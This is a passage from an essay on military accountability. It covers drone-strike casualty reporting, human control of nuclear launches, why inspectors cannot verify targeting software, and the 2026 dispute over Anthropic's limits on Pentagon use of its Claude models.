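Soldiers' deaths become known because their families speak to reporters, but deaths from a drone strike in a remote district may go unreported. Voters can hardly hold a government accountable for deaths they never hear about. Publishing regular figures on strikes and casualties would at least show that a campaign exists and whether it is growing. In Walsh's experiment, the prospect of civilian deaths seemed to lower support for an attack more than American casualties did, so the figures might matter to voters.

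In 2016 President Obama ordered annual reports on US strikes outside active war zones, including those by the CIA. The first figures, for 2009 to 2015, were 473 strikes and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths. President Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019. His administration called it superfluous because Congress already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties, but that law does not cover the CIA.

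The biggest weakness is that the government controls the count. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British group, had found at least 380 civilian deaths over the same years in its own records, more than three times the top of the official range. Differences over who counts as a fighter can explain part of such a gap. The official report gave only totals, so outsiders could not compare it with their own records strike by strike. They could have done so if the report had included the date and place of each strike, which people on the ground already know.

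Data on AI would need the same detail. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan describes how The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI to help with targeting, and his name took two years to become public. Marijan wants armed forces to document decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use, because if they keep only internal records, nobody else can check their conduct.

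### Keeping AI out of nuclear launches

The case for human control is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a person can doubt a warning, as Petrov did in 1983. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for such control for the United States and China in November 2024, and 61 states had done so at a summit in Seoul two months earlier, as Vision of Humanity notes. An expert commission reporting to the same series of summits later proposed barring AI from authorising a nuclear strike. Congress has also made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

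These are policy statements, and no inspector checks whether governments follow them. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike also has a motive to break them, because a machine could retaliate after everyone with authority was dead. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that purpose, though it reportedly kept a human crew in the final step.

A firm ban would still be worth having, since a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. But the August argument is about wars that leaders are tempted to start because they expect small losses. No government expects small losses from a nuclear war, so the ban would do little to prevent the wars in that argument.

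### Why inspectors can't count software

Arms control has worked best for things that are large and slow to build. Under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, every long-range missile had its own identification number, the two sides exchanged lists, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Any unlisted missile that inspectors found was a violation. A hidden missile force would have needed factories, silos or vehicles that satellites might see.

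Software needs none of these. An engineer can copy it onto a thousand drones in an afternoon and remove it before an inspection. Suppose that 100 of an army's 10,000 drones carry forbidden software that lets them choose their own targets. Inspectors who check 50 drones at random have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If the army loads the software only after the inspectors leave, the chance is zero, however many drones they check. A digital fingerprint could prove that a drone held the approved version on the day of the inspection, but not that it would still carry that version in a war.

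Inspections also give away secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit sites, which would also have given them a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Inspecting targeting software could reveal even more, because an inspector who read the code would learn what the weapon looks for and how to hide from it.

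Daley discusses limits on training advanced AI, where inspectors can monitor data centres and chips. Data centres are large, and special chips could keep hard-to-falsify records of their own use. Drone software can run on a small, cheap computer, so inspectors would have no comparable site to monitor.

Investigators can sometimes establish the facts after an attack. In Zaporizhzhia they could read the drone's code, but other armies can encrypt theirs. The investigators also got this evidence only after three people had died.

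This problem is much smaller for rules on the threshold for using force, because nobody needs to read the code to check whether they were followed. A parliament knows whether it has voted, and people who are bombed know that it happened. A government can still deny that a strike was its own, particularly if an intelligence agency carried it out, but it has to keep making such denials as the number of strikes grows.

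### Can suppliers set the limit?

Companies know what their software can do and could refuse to supply it for some uses. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to license its Claude models to the Pentagon for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, according to Vision of Humanity. The company worried that the weapons might attack civilians or friendly soldiers.

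The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It had a serious argument that elected governments, rather than companies, answer for military decisions. Commanders also need to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool during an operation. But the department was also in a hurry to adopt AI. In January Hegseth had ordered it to find and remove "bureaucratic barriers" to using the technology.

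On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Hiebert describes as a ban on doing business with the Pentagon's many contractors. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. Hours later, American forces were using Claude in the attack on Iran because it was part of the Maven targeting platform. Legal experts expected the designation to fail in court, but the Pentagon had signed a replacement deal with OpenAI on the day of the ban, and Elon Musk's xAI was also supplying its Grok model.

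Anthropic kept to its limit, but the limit did not bind its customer. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line starts "a race to the bottom". OpenAI set its own limit by supplying its models only through the cloud. Its head of national security argued that this keeps the models out of weapons, because weapons need software on board. The head of OpenAI's robotics team still resigned within days.

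Autonomous drones may not need the companies that make large language models, since the one in Zaporizhzhia reportedly relied on image recognition. If all these companies refused, it would hinder planning and analysis more than it would hinder such drones.

Neither company's limit covered the decision to go to war. Claude could help plan strikes on Iran without breaking Anthropic's terms, and was reportedly important in the January raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei's objection also weakens as the technology becomes more reliable. To affect the threshold for war, a company would have to refuse planning work for any operation that the legislature had not approved. The company would then be judging the war rather than its product, and the Pentagon's argument about who answers to voters would apply more strongly.
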